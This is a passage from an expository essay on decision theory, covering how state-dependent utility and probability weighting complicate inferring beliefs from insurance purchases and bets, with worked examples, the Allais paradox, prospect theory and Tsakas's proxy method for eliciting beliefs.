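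Averages may also hide differences between people. In data on older Europeans, De Donder and colleagues found that worse health lowers marginal utility for people with low incomes and raises it for those with the highest incomes. They suggest that richer people may adapt better, for example by paying for restaurant deliveries and services at home. This could be another reason for the high value of money among Vanguard clients, whose median financial wealth was about $528,000. De Donder and colleagues found a similar pattern whether they measured health by chronic conditions or by limits on daily activities, so the type of illness cannot be the whole explanation.

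Their review lists six earlier studies that found bad health raises marginal utility, four that found the opposite, and one that found no significant relationship. An adviser who knows only that a client might fall ill cannot safely assume the direction of the effect.

### How much cover should a client buy?

These estimates differ enough to change advice. Suppose a client will have wealth of 100 if healthy and 40 if ill, in thousands of dollars. The chance of illness is 25% and insurance is actuarially fair. Utility is the logarithm of wealth, multiplied by k if the client is ill. De Donder and colleagues use the same form and add a separate term for the unhappiness of illness itself, but that term doesn't affect how much insurance to buy.

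Cover of C costs 0.25C, so the client ends up with 100 − 0.25C if healthy and 40 + 0.75C if ill. The marginal utility of logarithmic wealth is 1 divided by wealth. By the rule for fair insurance, the best cover makes marginal utility equal in the two states:

k / (40 + 0.75C) = 1 / (100 − 0.25C), which gives C = (100k − 40) / (0.75 + 0.25k).

| | k = 0.8 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best cover | 42.1 | 60 | 76.2 |
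| Premium | 10.5 | 15 | 19.0 |
| Wealth if healthy | 89.5 | 85 | 81.0 |
| Wealth if ill | 71.6 | 85 | 97.1 |

All three clients have the same wealth, face the same risk and believe the same probability. With k = 1, the client should insure the whole loss of 60. With k = 0.8, which is within the range Finkelstein and colleagues found, the client should leave nearly a third of it uninsured. With k = 1.2, a smaller effect than Kools and Knoef found, the client should buy more cover than the loss and so have more money when ill than when healthy. The extra cover makes sense for someone who will need to pay for help at home, though it would look strange on a form that listed only financial losses.

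### Inferring beliefs from a purchase

Suppose an observer sees the first client buy cover of 42 and tries to infer how likely the client thinks illness is. The observer knows the client's wealth and the price of insurance, and assumes that k = 1. The cover leaves the client with 71.6 if ill and 89.5 if healthy, a ratio of 0.8. Someone with k = 1 who accepted the 25% chance would have chosen a ratio of 1. The observer therefore concludes that the client puts the odds of illness at 0.8 times the odds in the fair price. The fair odds are 1 to 3, so the client's odds would be 0.267, a probability of about 21%.

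The client in fact believes, correctly, that the chance is 25%. An adviser who trusted the inference would think the client was underestimating the risk and would recommend cover of 60. A client who took that advice would lose about an eighth of the expected utility gained by buying the best cover instead of none. Telling the client that the chance is 25% would not change their choice. To get them to choose cover of 60 on their own, the adviser would have to convince them, falsely, that the chance was about 29%.

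The same assumption leads to the opposite mistake with the third client. The observer sees cover of 76, infers that the client believes the risk is about 29%, and recommends buying less. The error grows as k moves further from 1. With k = 2, the value that fits a choice of $160,000 and $60,000 in Ameriks and colleagues' survey, the best cover would be 128 and the observer would infer a believed risk of 40%.

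A fourth client might have k = 1 and mistakenly believe that the chance of illness is 21%. This client would also buy cover of 42, and would be right to raise it to 60 on learning the true chance. By the rescaling argument, the first and fourth clients would make the same choice from any other set of policies, so the adviser could not tell from their purchases which of them to correct.

Economists face the reverse problem when they use insurance to measure state-dependence. *Approaches to Estimating Health State Dependence*, a 2009 overview by Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo, describes people's willingness to pay for insurance as a natural source of evidence. But willingness to pay reveals the value of money in illness only if we know how likely buyers think illness is, whether they weight that probability, and what they think of the policies on offer. Ameriks and colleagues note that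 other researchers inferred a low value of money in poor health from how few people own long-term-care insurance, but suggest that people may want money for care and still refuse the available policies because the policies are poor.

Estimates of risk attitude can go wrong in a similar way. In Leive and Sun's simulations, people who get less value from money in bad health spend more of it earlier, while they are still healthy, so their spending is less even over time than that of people with state-independent utility. An economist who ignored state-dependence would mistake this unevenness for lower risk aversion.

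Mononen describes a government that wants more people to wear seat belts. If people don't wear them because they are uncomfortable, the government should have the belts redesigned. If people think only reckless drivers have accidents, it should tell them about the risks. If the government wrongly assumed the second explanation, it would spend money telling people what they already knew and leave the belts uncomfortable.

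## What extra evidence can reveal a person's beliefs?

Mrs Smith could ask her husband what he thinks her chances are. The downhearted husband, who thinks the odds are even but would enjoy money half as much if she died, could answer "fifty-fifty", and his answer wouldn't depend on how much he would value money in either case. Some theories of probability start from such judgements rather than bets. In his 1970 textbook *Optimal Statistical Decisions*, the statistician Morris DeGroot began with a person's judgements that one event is more likely than another and derived numerical probabilities from them.

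Asking a person for a probability is easy, but it reveals their belief only if they answer sincerely and would act on the answer. A husband who wants to keep his wife's spirits up may say that she has an 80% chance of surviving. Economists usually try to prevent this with a scoring rule, which pays people more the closer their stated probability comes to what happens. Tsakas shows that this brings back the original problem, because the best answer then depends on what money is worth to the person in each state. The downhearted husband would again give a one-in-three chance of death.

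Economists have therefore looked for evidence that is more closely tied to choice than bare statements are, but more informative than ordinary bets.

### Imaginary lotteries

Karni and Schmeidler proposed asking people to rank imaginary lotteries that determine both the prize and the state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved a similar theorem in the paper that contains the dollars and yen example.

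For Mr Smith, the best of these outcomes might be "$100 and she has recovered" and the worst "$0 and she has died". Suppose he finds "$0 and she has recovered" exactly as good as a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst, and "$100 and she has died" as good as a 5% chance of the best and a 95% chance of the worst. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 100 for the best, an extra $100 is then worth 10 points to him if she lives and 5 if she dies. His own opinion of her chances doesn't affect these answers, because each lottery states the probabilities. His real bets would imply odds of 2 to 1 on her survival if money were worth the same to him either way. Because it is worth twice as much to him if she survives, he actually thinks she is as likely to die as to recover.

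The method assumes that he can set his own beliefs aside, and that he ranks prizes within each state as he does in real choices. It also works for the cautious and ascetic husbands. For the devastated husband, it would show that money would mean nothing to him if his wife died. We would then know that his bets are no evidence that he thinks her death is impossible, but we still wouldn't know how likely he thinks it is.

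The drawback is that nobody can offer Mr Smith a choice between his wife's recovery and her death. Baccelli calls these "impossible choices". Unlike the impossible acts in Savage's redescription, each lottery makes sense on its own, but the choice between them does not.

A 1983 paper by Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposes a less demanding method. Mr Smith compares only lotteries that give his wife the same stated chance of survival, so he is at least describing choices he could face if he believed that figure. But Baccelli notes that this evidence does not guarantee a unique probability, because the theorist's result may depend on which figure Mr Smith was asked to imagine.

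### Very large stakes

In 1999 Karni proposed methods that use bets with very large prizes, in one paper of his own and another with Jean-Yves Jaffray. The methods assume that utility has upper and lower limits, however much a person wins or loses. If the stakes are large enough, winning brings the person's utility close to the upper limit and losing brings it close to the lower one, whatever they had before.

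Suppose a property expert will have $300,000 if house prices rise and $100,000 if they fall, and thinks the two equally likely. Her utility for wealth of w thousand dollars is w/(100 + |w|), which always lies between −1 and 1. If she can win or lose $100,000, winning rather than losing adds 0.67 to her utility if prices fall but only 0.13 if they rise. She therefore bets as if the chance of a rise were about 17%. At stakes of $10 million, winning rather than losing adds about 1.98 in both cases, so her bets imply the 50% she believes.

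Besides being bounded, utility must have upper and lower limits that are equally far apart in every state. If Mr Smith would enjoy everything half as much after his wife's death, that distance would be halved too, and bets of any size would imply the same one-in-three chance.

The method requires either enormous payments or hypothetical ones, as Tsakas points out and Karni acknowledged. Jaffray and Karni also proposed measuring a person's hidden gains and losses in each state, then measuring beliefs in the usual way. That could work for the property expert, whose utility varies only because of the houses she owns, but not for Mr Smith, because his grief is not a hidden payment.

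### Choices by people who can influence the event

Drèze argued from 1961 onwards that we can learn more about people's beliefs when they have some power over the event they are betting on. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, gives the example of a manager who can advise a colleague for or against promoting an employee, and so move the chance of promotion anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4. An observer sees the manager's bets but not her advice.

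Suppose a dollar is worth twice as much to an adviser if an employee is promoted, she has no other interest in the promotion, and she can give advice without effort. She holds a bet that pays $100 if the employee is promoted and some other amount if not. When the other amount is below $200, she prefers the promotion and argues for it. Her advice makes the promotion 3/4 likely, so she has a 1/4 chance of receiving any dollar we add to the other amount. Above $200 she argues against the promotion, and that chance rises to 3/4. An observer who sees the value she places on an extra dollar triple at $200 can infer that $100 with the promotion is worth as much to her as $200 without it. Ordinary bets cannot provide this comparison between states.

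Drèze assumed, as this example does, that exerting influence does not itself make a person worse off. Karni later allowed that it might, but assumed that the observer can see what the person does. Both claimed that influence is enough to solve the problem of state-dependent utility, but Baccelli concludes that in general it is not. One difficulty is that people may be able to influence only some of the uncertain events. If the manager can affect whether the employee is promoted but not which of two departments the employee would join, the rescaling argument still applies to the two departments. Mr Smith has no influence at all over his wife's operation.

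### Choices after new information

Ann and Dana rank every policy alike but respond differently to news. Once both accept a forecast that puts the chance of the $1,000 loss at 15%, Ann will pay at most $150 for insurance and Dana will pay at most about $284. An adviser who knows they both accept the forecast can calculate that a dollar is worth 2.25 times as much to Dana if the loss occurs as if it doesn't. The adviser can then work out from the $200 she was willing to pay before the forecast that she had put the chance of loss at 10%.

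An adviser with a good forecast can use this test in practice, but it assumes that Dana fully accepts the forecast, that she doesn't weight the probability, and that the news doesn't change what money is worth to her. It would not work with Mr Smith, who is an expert and may see no reason to adopt anyone else's figure.

The economist Jay Lu's 2019 method uses many decisions, each made after a separate piece of information. In a simplified version, a doctor decides whether to treat each patient after a test that is positive for 80% of people with a disease and 20% of people without it. She treats everyone who tests positive and nobody else, which comes to 35% of her patients. If q is the chance she gives a patient of having the disease before the test, then

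0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.35, so q = 0.25.

The answer does not depend on how much she dreads missing a case, but it does assume that she knows how accurate the test is and that positive results are as common as she expected. As Tsakas notes, the method suits hiring, lending and medical advice, where there are many similar decisions to observe. It is harder to apply to Mrs Smith, who will have only one operation.

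### The proxy method

Tsakas's own method, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026, uses the same kind of equation for a single event. Suppose the paralysed husband in the earlier example is in a trial of a new drug, and his wife knows that he has a 50% chance of receiving the drug and a 50% chance of receiving a placebo. She cares a great deal whether he recovers, but whether or not he does, she doesn't mind which treatment he received. Tsakas calls the treatment a proxy.

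Before the outcome is known, an economist asks her how likely it is that he received the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he stays paralysed. The economist later pays her for the accuracy of the answer that applies. A dollar may be worth far more to her if he recovers. But given either outcome, it is worth the same whether he received the drug or the placebo, so she has no reason to distort her answers.

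Suppose she says 60% if he recovers and 20% if he does not. Let r be the chance she gives his recovery, taking both treatments into account. Her answers must average out to the known 50%:

0.6r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.5, so r = 0.75.

We can now fill in the probability of every combination.

| | He recovers | He stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Placebo | 30% | 20% | 50% |
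| Total | 75% | 25% | 100% |

If he received the placebo, she gives him a 30/50, or 60%, chance of recovery. Since a placebo should make no difference to his illness, she would have given him the same chance if there had been no trial.

Once we know her belief, we can also measure her utility. If a dollar were always worth the same to her, her indifference about the $10,000 insurance policy would imply that she believes he has a 90% chance of recovery. If she actually believes the chance is 60%, a dollar must be worth six times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

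Tsakas states four conditions for a proxy:

- Once the state is known, the person has no stake in the proxy.
- Some event involving the proxy, here receiving the placebo, leaves the person with the belief we want to measure.
- The person accepts the known probabilities of the proxy.
- The proxy is informative enough about the state. With two states, this means that the two answers must differ. If the wife had said 50% both times, any value of r would have solved the equation.

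With more states, the proxy needs at least as many possible values as there are states, and no state's set of answers can be a weighted combination of the other states' sets. If we assume the condition about stakes holds, the person's answers can show whether the proxy is informative enough. Choices cannot confirm the other three conditions.

A gene that half of all men carry could serve as a proxy without a drug trial, if it is linked to recovery and has no other effects. The wife doesn't know whether her husband has the gene, so her overall probability of recovery is already the belief we want to measure.

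An economist can also construct a proxy. Tsakas suggests collecting predictions from doctors, medical students or AI tools. The economist puts a green ball in an urn for each prediction of recovery and a red ball for each prediction of paralysis, adds some meaningless balls, half green and half red, and draws one ball. If it is green, the economist tells the wife what share of the green balls are real predictions. She then gives the probability that the drawn ball is a real prediction, first supposing that her husband recovers and then supposing that he does not.

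The share must refer to the green balls alone. In Tsakas's 2022 draft, half of a group of doctors are experts, who predict recovery for 80% of patients who will recover and 20% of those who will not. The others are charlatans who guess at random. Suppose the wife knows this and hears that one of the doctors has predicted recovery. If she gives her husband a 10% chance of recovering, she will think there is about a 34% chance that the doctor is an expert, compared with about 60% if she gives her husband a 90% chance. The economist would then need to know her belief about her husband's recovery in order to measure it.

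### When the proxy fails

Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in econometrics. Suppose we want to know how much schooling raises earnings, but more able people may both study longer and earn more. We might use the distance from people's childhood homes to the nearest college as the instrument, if it affects how long they study but has no other effect on their earnings. We cannot prove from the data that it has no other effect, but this may be easier to believe than that ability doesn't matter. Similarly, the assumption that the wife cares about the treatment only because of its effect on her husband's health is easier to believe than the assumption that money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers.

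The assumption about stakes would fail if the drug had serious side effects. Suppose she would have to pay to treat them, so that if her husband stayed paralysed, a dollar would be worth twice as much to her if he had taken the drug as it would if he had taken the placebo. She would still believe there was a 20% chance that he had taken the drug, but she would bet as if it were 33%. The economist would then calculate that she gives him a 50% chance of recovery on the placebo, instead of 60%. In an example from Tsakas's draft, a mathematics student enters a contest, and the proxy is whether her rivals received extra training. If she loses, she might prefer that her rivals had been well trained, so she could have a stake in the proxy even after she knows the result.

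The placebo condition could also fail if the husband knows about the trial, because hope alone might help him recover. The wife's belief given the placebo would then no longer match her belief without the trial. And if, like the devastated husband, she placed no value on money while her husband was paralysed, payment would give her no reason to answer the question about that case carefully.

A proxy that is barely related to recovery gives unreliable estimates, just as an instrument that barely affects schooling does. Suppose the wife thinks the drug hardly works, and her true answers are 52% and 47%. These imply a 60% chance of recovery overall, but if she rounds them to 50% and 45%, the equation gives 100%.

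People may also reason badly about conditional probabilities. Suppose the wife reacts too weakly to evidence, so that the odds she reports are the square root of the correct odds. She would say 55% and 33% instead of 60% and 20%, and the economist would calculate a 69% chance of recovery on the placebo. Tsakas's draft proposes measuring such biases in separate tasks and correcting for them. Here, the economist would square the odds she reports and get the correct answer, 60%. *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences* (2025) takes a more general approach to people who do not follow Bayes's rule, giving conditions under which we can infer their preferences, beliefs and ways of updating from choices between menus of acts that become available later, depending on the state.

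The way the economist explains the payments can also affect the answers. In an experiment by David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson, cited in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025), people reported more accurate beliefs when told only that honesty would maximise their expected payment than when given the details of a common scoring rule. The proxy method may therefore work better if the wife trusts the economist than if she tries to work out the best answer herself.

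### Are beliefs whatever bets reveal?

Baccelli argues that if a person has no influence over an event, no complete solution to the problem can rely on choices alone. The proxy method is not a counterexample, even though the wife's answers are in effect bets with real payments. Someone could still claim that she gives recovery a 90% chance overall, if they also claimed that she disbelieves the announced 50% and privately gives the drug a 56% chance (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Offering her a bet on the drug would not settle this. She thinks the drug and recovery tend to go together, so the bet would tend to pay out when money is worth more to her. Tsakas accepts that choices can show that something is not a proxy but can never prove that it is one. The method still needs assumptions, but replacing an implausible assumption with more plausible ones is a real advance.

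One response is to stop trying to identify beliefs, because the products of probability and utility are enough to predict many choices. Baccelli cites the decision theorist Robert Nau for a detailed defence of this view. It may satisfy an economist who wants to predict demand for insurance, but it would not help Mrs Smith, who wants to know her chances.

Another response is to define a person's beliefs as the probabilities that Savage's method derives from their bets. On this definition, Ann and Dana both believed the chance of loss was 20% before they heard the forecast. But after accepting the forecast of 15%, Dana bets as if the chance were 28%, so a forecast below her estimate would have made her raise it. A much simpler explanation is that she believed 10%, now believes 15%, and needs money more if the loss occurs. Tsakas notes that his theorem could support a better definition, on which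 beliefs are the probabilities that the proxy method finds, though he thinks people have actual beliefs for the method to discover.

If that is right, bets are evidence of belief, and so are sincere statements. Researchers can also check statements against choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), a paper on beliefs elicited from language models, uses the condition that, with an agent's belief held fixed, the rest of the context should not affect how it acts. The paper proves that probability weighting and loss aversion cannot explain a violation if they depend on the context only through the belief. Satisfying the condition is weaker evidence that the agent reported its beliefs correctly. If the downhearted husband always reported the probability that a scoring rule made most profitable for him, his reports would predict his bets perfectly but still give his wife the wrong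 answer.

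## How do people depart from expected utility?

Ann, Bob, Dana and all four versions of Mr Smith maximise expected utility. Carol doesn't, because she treats a 10% chance of loss as if it were 20%. Her insurance purchase alone can't show this, since a different belief or utility would also explain it. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that rules out both explanations.

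### Allais's two choices

Someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets at random. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets out the four gambles like this:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
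| Gamble D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A, and also C to D. Let the utility of $0 be zero. If a person who maximises expected utility prefers B to A, then

u($1m) > 0.89 · u($1m) + 0.10 · u($5m), so 0.11 · u($1m) > 0.10 · u($5m).

If the same person prefers C to D, then

0.10 · u($5m) > 0.11 · u($1m).

These contradict each other, so no utilities fit both choices.

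State-dependent utility can't explain the usual choices either. Suppose money were worth a different amount to the person on every ticket, and they had odd beliefs about which ticket would come up. Tickets 1–89 would still add the same expected utility to A as to B, and the same to C as to D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Anyone who prefers B to A should therefore prefer D to C, whatever their beliefs and utilities. The usual choices don't fit this pattern, so they violate Savage's sure-thing principle.

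The pattern also appears when nobody states any probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 156 money managers to choose between bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones share index. One option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. Most managers (68%) chose the certain $25,000. A second problem was the same except that both options paid nothing if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell, and 77% chose the bet on $75,000. Just over half of the managers made both popular choices, which no beliefs about the index can reconcile with expected utility.

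We can still use expected utility if we redescribe the outcomes, as Savage did with the bathing suit. Mogensen traces this suggestion to Howard Raiffa. Someone who draws ticket 100 after choosing A may regret giving up a certain million, so their $0 is arguably a worse outcome than the $0 in gamble C. If we keep the outcomes as stated, we need a formula other than expected utility.

### Weighting outcomes by rank

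The simplest change would be to multiply each outcome's utility by w(p), a weight that depends on its probability, instead of by p. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, explain why this can violate dominance, meaning that a person values a plainly worse option more highly. Suppose a person has linear utility and gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.19 and a 5% chance a weight of 0.13. A ticket with a 10% chance of $100 is then worth $19 to them, while a worse ticket, with a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99, is worth nearly $26.

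Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, avoids this by applying w to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. For gamble A, with w(p) = p² as an example, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Order the outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each one, find the probability of getting that outcome or something better.
3. Apply w to these cumulative probabilities.
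4. Subtract the previous figure from each one. The differences are the decision weights.

| | $5 million | $1 million | $0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Probability of this or better | 0.10 | 0.99 | 1 |
| After applying w | 0.01 | 0.9801 | 1 |
| Decision weight | 0.01 | 0.9701 | 0.0199 |

The decision weights add up to 1. The 1% chance of nothing gets a weight of about 0.02, and the 10% chance of $5 million gets a weight of 0.01. Splitting the top prize into $100 and $99 no longer causes a problem, because the two prizes share the weight that the single prize had.

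In general, number the outcomes from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ, and let Pₖ be the probability of getting xₖ or better, with Pₙ₊₁ = 0. Then

RDU(f) = [w(P₁) − w(P₂)] · u(x₁) + [w(P₂) − w(P₃)] · u(x₂) + … + [w(Pₙ) − w(Pₙ₊₁)] · u(xₙ).

If w(p) = p, each difference is just the outcome's own probability, and the formula gives expected utility.

Probability weighting can produce Allais's choices. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 1.4. Expected utility favours A over B (1.03 to 1) and C over D (0.14 to 0.11). With w(p) = p², the value of A falls to 0.984, so the person chooses B, the certain million, but still prefers C to D (0.0140 to 0.0121).

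The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility has the same form. As Mogensen presents it, we start from the utility of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

REU(f) = u(x₁) + r(P₂) · [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ) · [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

Here u(x₂) appears twice, multiplied once by r(P₂) and once by −r(P₃), so its total weight is r(P₂) − r(P₃). The weights on the other outcomes are formed the same way, so the two formulas are identical when r and w are the same function. Buchak calls r the risk function and argues that a rational person need not have a linear one. She calls a person risk-avoidant if their r is convex, such as r(p) = p², which gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

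### What prospect theory adds

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose. The 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, uses rank-dependent weights but differs from the formula above in three ways.

The first is a reference point, usually what the person has now. People value gains and losses from that point instead of their total wealth. The second is loss aversion: a loss has more effect than a gain of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman's function for the value of x dollars is

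v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses.

In one experiment, people typically wanted a possible gain of $202 before they would accept a bet with an even chance of losing $100.

Finally, gains and losses have separate weighting functions, w⁺ and w⁻. Gains are ranked from the best downwards and losses from the worst upwards. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, a player rolls a die and receives that number of dollars if it is even, or pays it if it is odd. Winning $6 gets a weight of w⁺(1/6), and winning $4 gets w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6). Losing $5 gets w⁻(1/6), and losing $3 gets w⁻(1/3) − w⁻(1/6). The weights need not add up to 1 when a gamble mixes gains and losses.

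For both functions they used the formula

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated the probability-weighting parameter γ for each of 25 graduate students. The median was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, where a γ of 1 would mean no weighting.

| Probability | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for gains | 0.055 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
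| Weight for losses | 0.040 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

People give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. For gains, going from 99% to certainty adds 0.088 to the weight, about ten times as much as going from 10% to 11%. Allais's choices compare these two changes. With utilities of 1 for $1 million and 1.4 for $5 million, these weights put B ahead of A and C ahead of D. But the exponent of 0.88 would make $5 million worth about 4.1 times as much as $1 million, and the formula would then put A ahead of B. To explain Allais's choices with this w, we have to assume that utility flattens more quickly over millions of dollars than it did over the sums in the experiment.

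The same weights explain a second kind of reversal, the common ratio effect. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. This pattern violates expected utility, because the second pair is the first with both chances of winning divided by four. For a person with linear utility and the weights for gains, the 80% chance of $4,000 is worth about $2,430, less than the certain $3,000. In the second pair, the chance of $4,000 is worth about $1,040 and the chance of $3,000 about $870.

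### Lottery tickets and insurance

Someone who buys both lottery tickets and insurance pays to take one risk and to avoid another. This is awkward for expected utility with a single utility curve. If the curve bends downwards everywhere, the person should insure but never gamble at unfair odds, and if it bends upwards everywhere, they should gamble but never insure at unfair odds. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) suggested in *Prospect theory* that people may do both because they overweight low probabilities.

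Suppose a lottery ticket has a 1% chance of paying $1,000, and an insurance policy covers a 1% chance of losing $1,000. Each pays $10 on average. A person with linear utility and no loss aversion who used the weights in the table would pay up to $55 for the ticket and $40 for the policy. If we add the curvature and loss aversion that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, and count the price of the ticket as a loss when it doesn't win, the limits fall to about $15 and $26. The person would still buy both at $15 each, and would lose an average of $10 each time they bought the pair.

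Attitudes to risk reverse between low and high probabilities. The students' median value for a 5% chance of winning $100 was $14, but for a 95% chance it was only $78. They would typically pay $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100, but only $84 to avoid a 95% chance. So they sought risk when gains were unlikely or losses were likely, and avoided it when gains were likely or losses were unlikely. Twenty-two of the 25 students showed all four parts of this pattern.

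### Replications and individual differences

Twenty-five students are a small sample, but much larger studies have found similar patterns. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, asked 4,098 people in 19 countries most of the original 1979 questions. The results replicated for 94% of the questions and for 12 of the 13 comparisons, though the effects were usually smaller than in 1979. The comparison that did not replicate tested whether people's attitudes to risk reverse when gains become losses. This reversal was the least reliable of the effects.

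Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers. On a scale where 1 means that people respond fully to changes in probability, the average was 0.68. They predict that a new study would almost certainly find a value below 1, but they can't say precisely what it would be, because the study features they recorded explained only about a fifth of the variation. The method of questioning mattered most. Brown, Imai and colleagues averaged 607 estimates of loss aversion and got 1.96, a little below the 1992 estimate of 2.25.

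Allais's own examples have held up less well as evidence of a general preference. One reason is that random errors can produce the common ratio effect. Dividing all the probabilities by four shrinks the difference in expected utility between the two options, so people may make more mistakes in the second pair. If 80% choose the certain $3,000 in the first pair, random errors in the second will push the share choosing the safer option towards 50%, and the group will seem more willing to take risks. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, instead compared the values that 900 people put on the options, and found no systematic preference of this kind. In contrast, *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences*, a working paper, separates preferences from errors for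 each person and finds real preferences behind both of Allais's effects.

A larger experiment suggests that these effects depend on the probabilities used. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested 2,102 people on 20 combinations of probabilities. Earlier research had mostly stayed close to the classic examples, and near those examples they found both effects. In Allais's gambles, the risky option wins on ten of the last eleven tickets. When they made that chance much smaller, people took more risk in the first pair than in the second, the opposite of what Allais described. The usual versions of prospect theory don't predict this. Preferences also varied widely between people. The most common combination accounted for only 15% of observations, and about half of the variation in valuations reflected real differences in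 preference rather than noise.

An adviser can therefore expect most clients to give small probabilities too much weight when the probabilities are stated, but shouldn't assume that any particular client's weights match the 1992 table.

### Does the ranking matter?

Bernheim and Sprenger tested whether a prize's decision weight depends on its rank among the possible prizes, as it does in rank-dependent theories but not in simple weighting. One of their lotteries had a 40% chance of paying X, a 30% chance of $24 and a 30% chance of $18. They added $5 to the $24 prize and asked how much they could take off the $18 prize before the participant would rather have the original lottery. When X is $30 or more, $24 is the middle prize. When X is $23 or less, $24 becomes the best prize, and under rank-dependent theories its decision weight should jump even though its probability is still 30%.

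Standard estimates of w implied that the acceptable cut should change by 22% to 46%, depending on the probabilities. In this lottery, the average cut was $4.34 with X above $24 and $4.32 with X below it, and across the experiment the change never exceeded 3%. Yet the same people responded unevenly to changes in probability. Bernheim and Sprenger concluded that people weight probabilities but not according to rank. But simple weighting implies that people should value a lottery more when one prize is split into two slightly different prizes, and they valued it less, perhaps because they dislike complicated lotteries.

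Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, argued that the experiment had captured rules of thumb instead of preferences. Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, adds that differences of a few dollars gave people little reason to think, and that many may have ignored X because it was the same in both lotteries. An earlier test with differences of at least €20 had mostly supported rank dependence. He also shows that simple weighting can make a lottery worth more than six times its largest prize. Take a lottery with 100 equally likely outcomes, where 99 are just over $1 and the last is nothing. Simple weighting gives each outcome a weight of 0.055, which makes the lottery worth $6.90.

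Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, repeated the test on about 700 people, with training, fewer decisions and prizes up to 16 times as large. They also changed X slightly between the two lotteries so that people could not ignore it. The average effect of rank was again close to zero. The largest change between the two rankings of the $24 prize, or its scaled-up equivalent, was about 15%, opposite to the predicted direction. The study answers most of the practical objections, though not Wakker's point about the 100-outcome lottery. Wakker lists 59 findings that contradict prospect theory, but thinks no better descriptive theory is available. Wakker (2024) was still contesting Bernheim and Sprenger's results.

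The dispute matters little for Carol, who faces one possible loss or none, because both kinds of theory multiply that loss by w(p). The dispute matters more for a client choosing between investments or treatments with many possible results, because an adviser who knew how the client weighted single probabilities still wouldn't know how to combine those weights.

### Same probabilities and utilities, different choices

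*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two people, Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner. Restaurant A is excellent but takes no reservations, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table. Restaurant B is mediocre, but they are certain to get a table. Both value dinner at A more than twice as much as dinner at B. Nate tries A, and Kate books B.

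Suppose dinner at A is worth 2.2 times as much as dinner at B, and missing out is worth nothing. If Nate gives the 50% chance a weight of 0.5, A scores 1.1 and B scores 1. If Kate gives it a weight of 0.42, as in the table, A scores 0.92, which is less than B. An assistant who had only their probabilities and utilities would send both of them to A.

Kate's booking, like Carol's insurance, could also come from a different belief or a different utility. If an assistant asked her and ruled out both, it would still have to choose between a weight of 0.50 and one of 0.42, and its recommendation depends on that choice.

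## Can beliefs be recovered from people who do not maximise expected utility?

Carol believes a loss has a 10% chance of happening but insures against it as if the chance were 20%, so we can't infer her belief directly from the price she pays. We can recover it without knowing how she weights probabilities. Suppose the loss would fall on a neighbour, so that Carol has no stake in it. We offer her a choice between $100 if the loss occurs and $100 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 numbered balls shows a number from 1 to k, and we change k until she is indifferent. She weights both chances with the same function w, so at that point w(p) = w(k/100), where p is the probability she gives the loss. Since w always rises with the probability, k/100 must equal p. Carol is indifferent at k = 10, which matches her belief.

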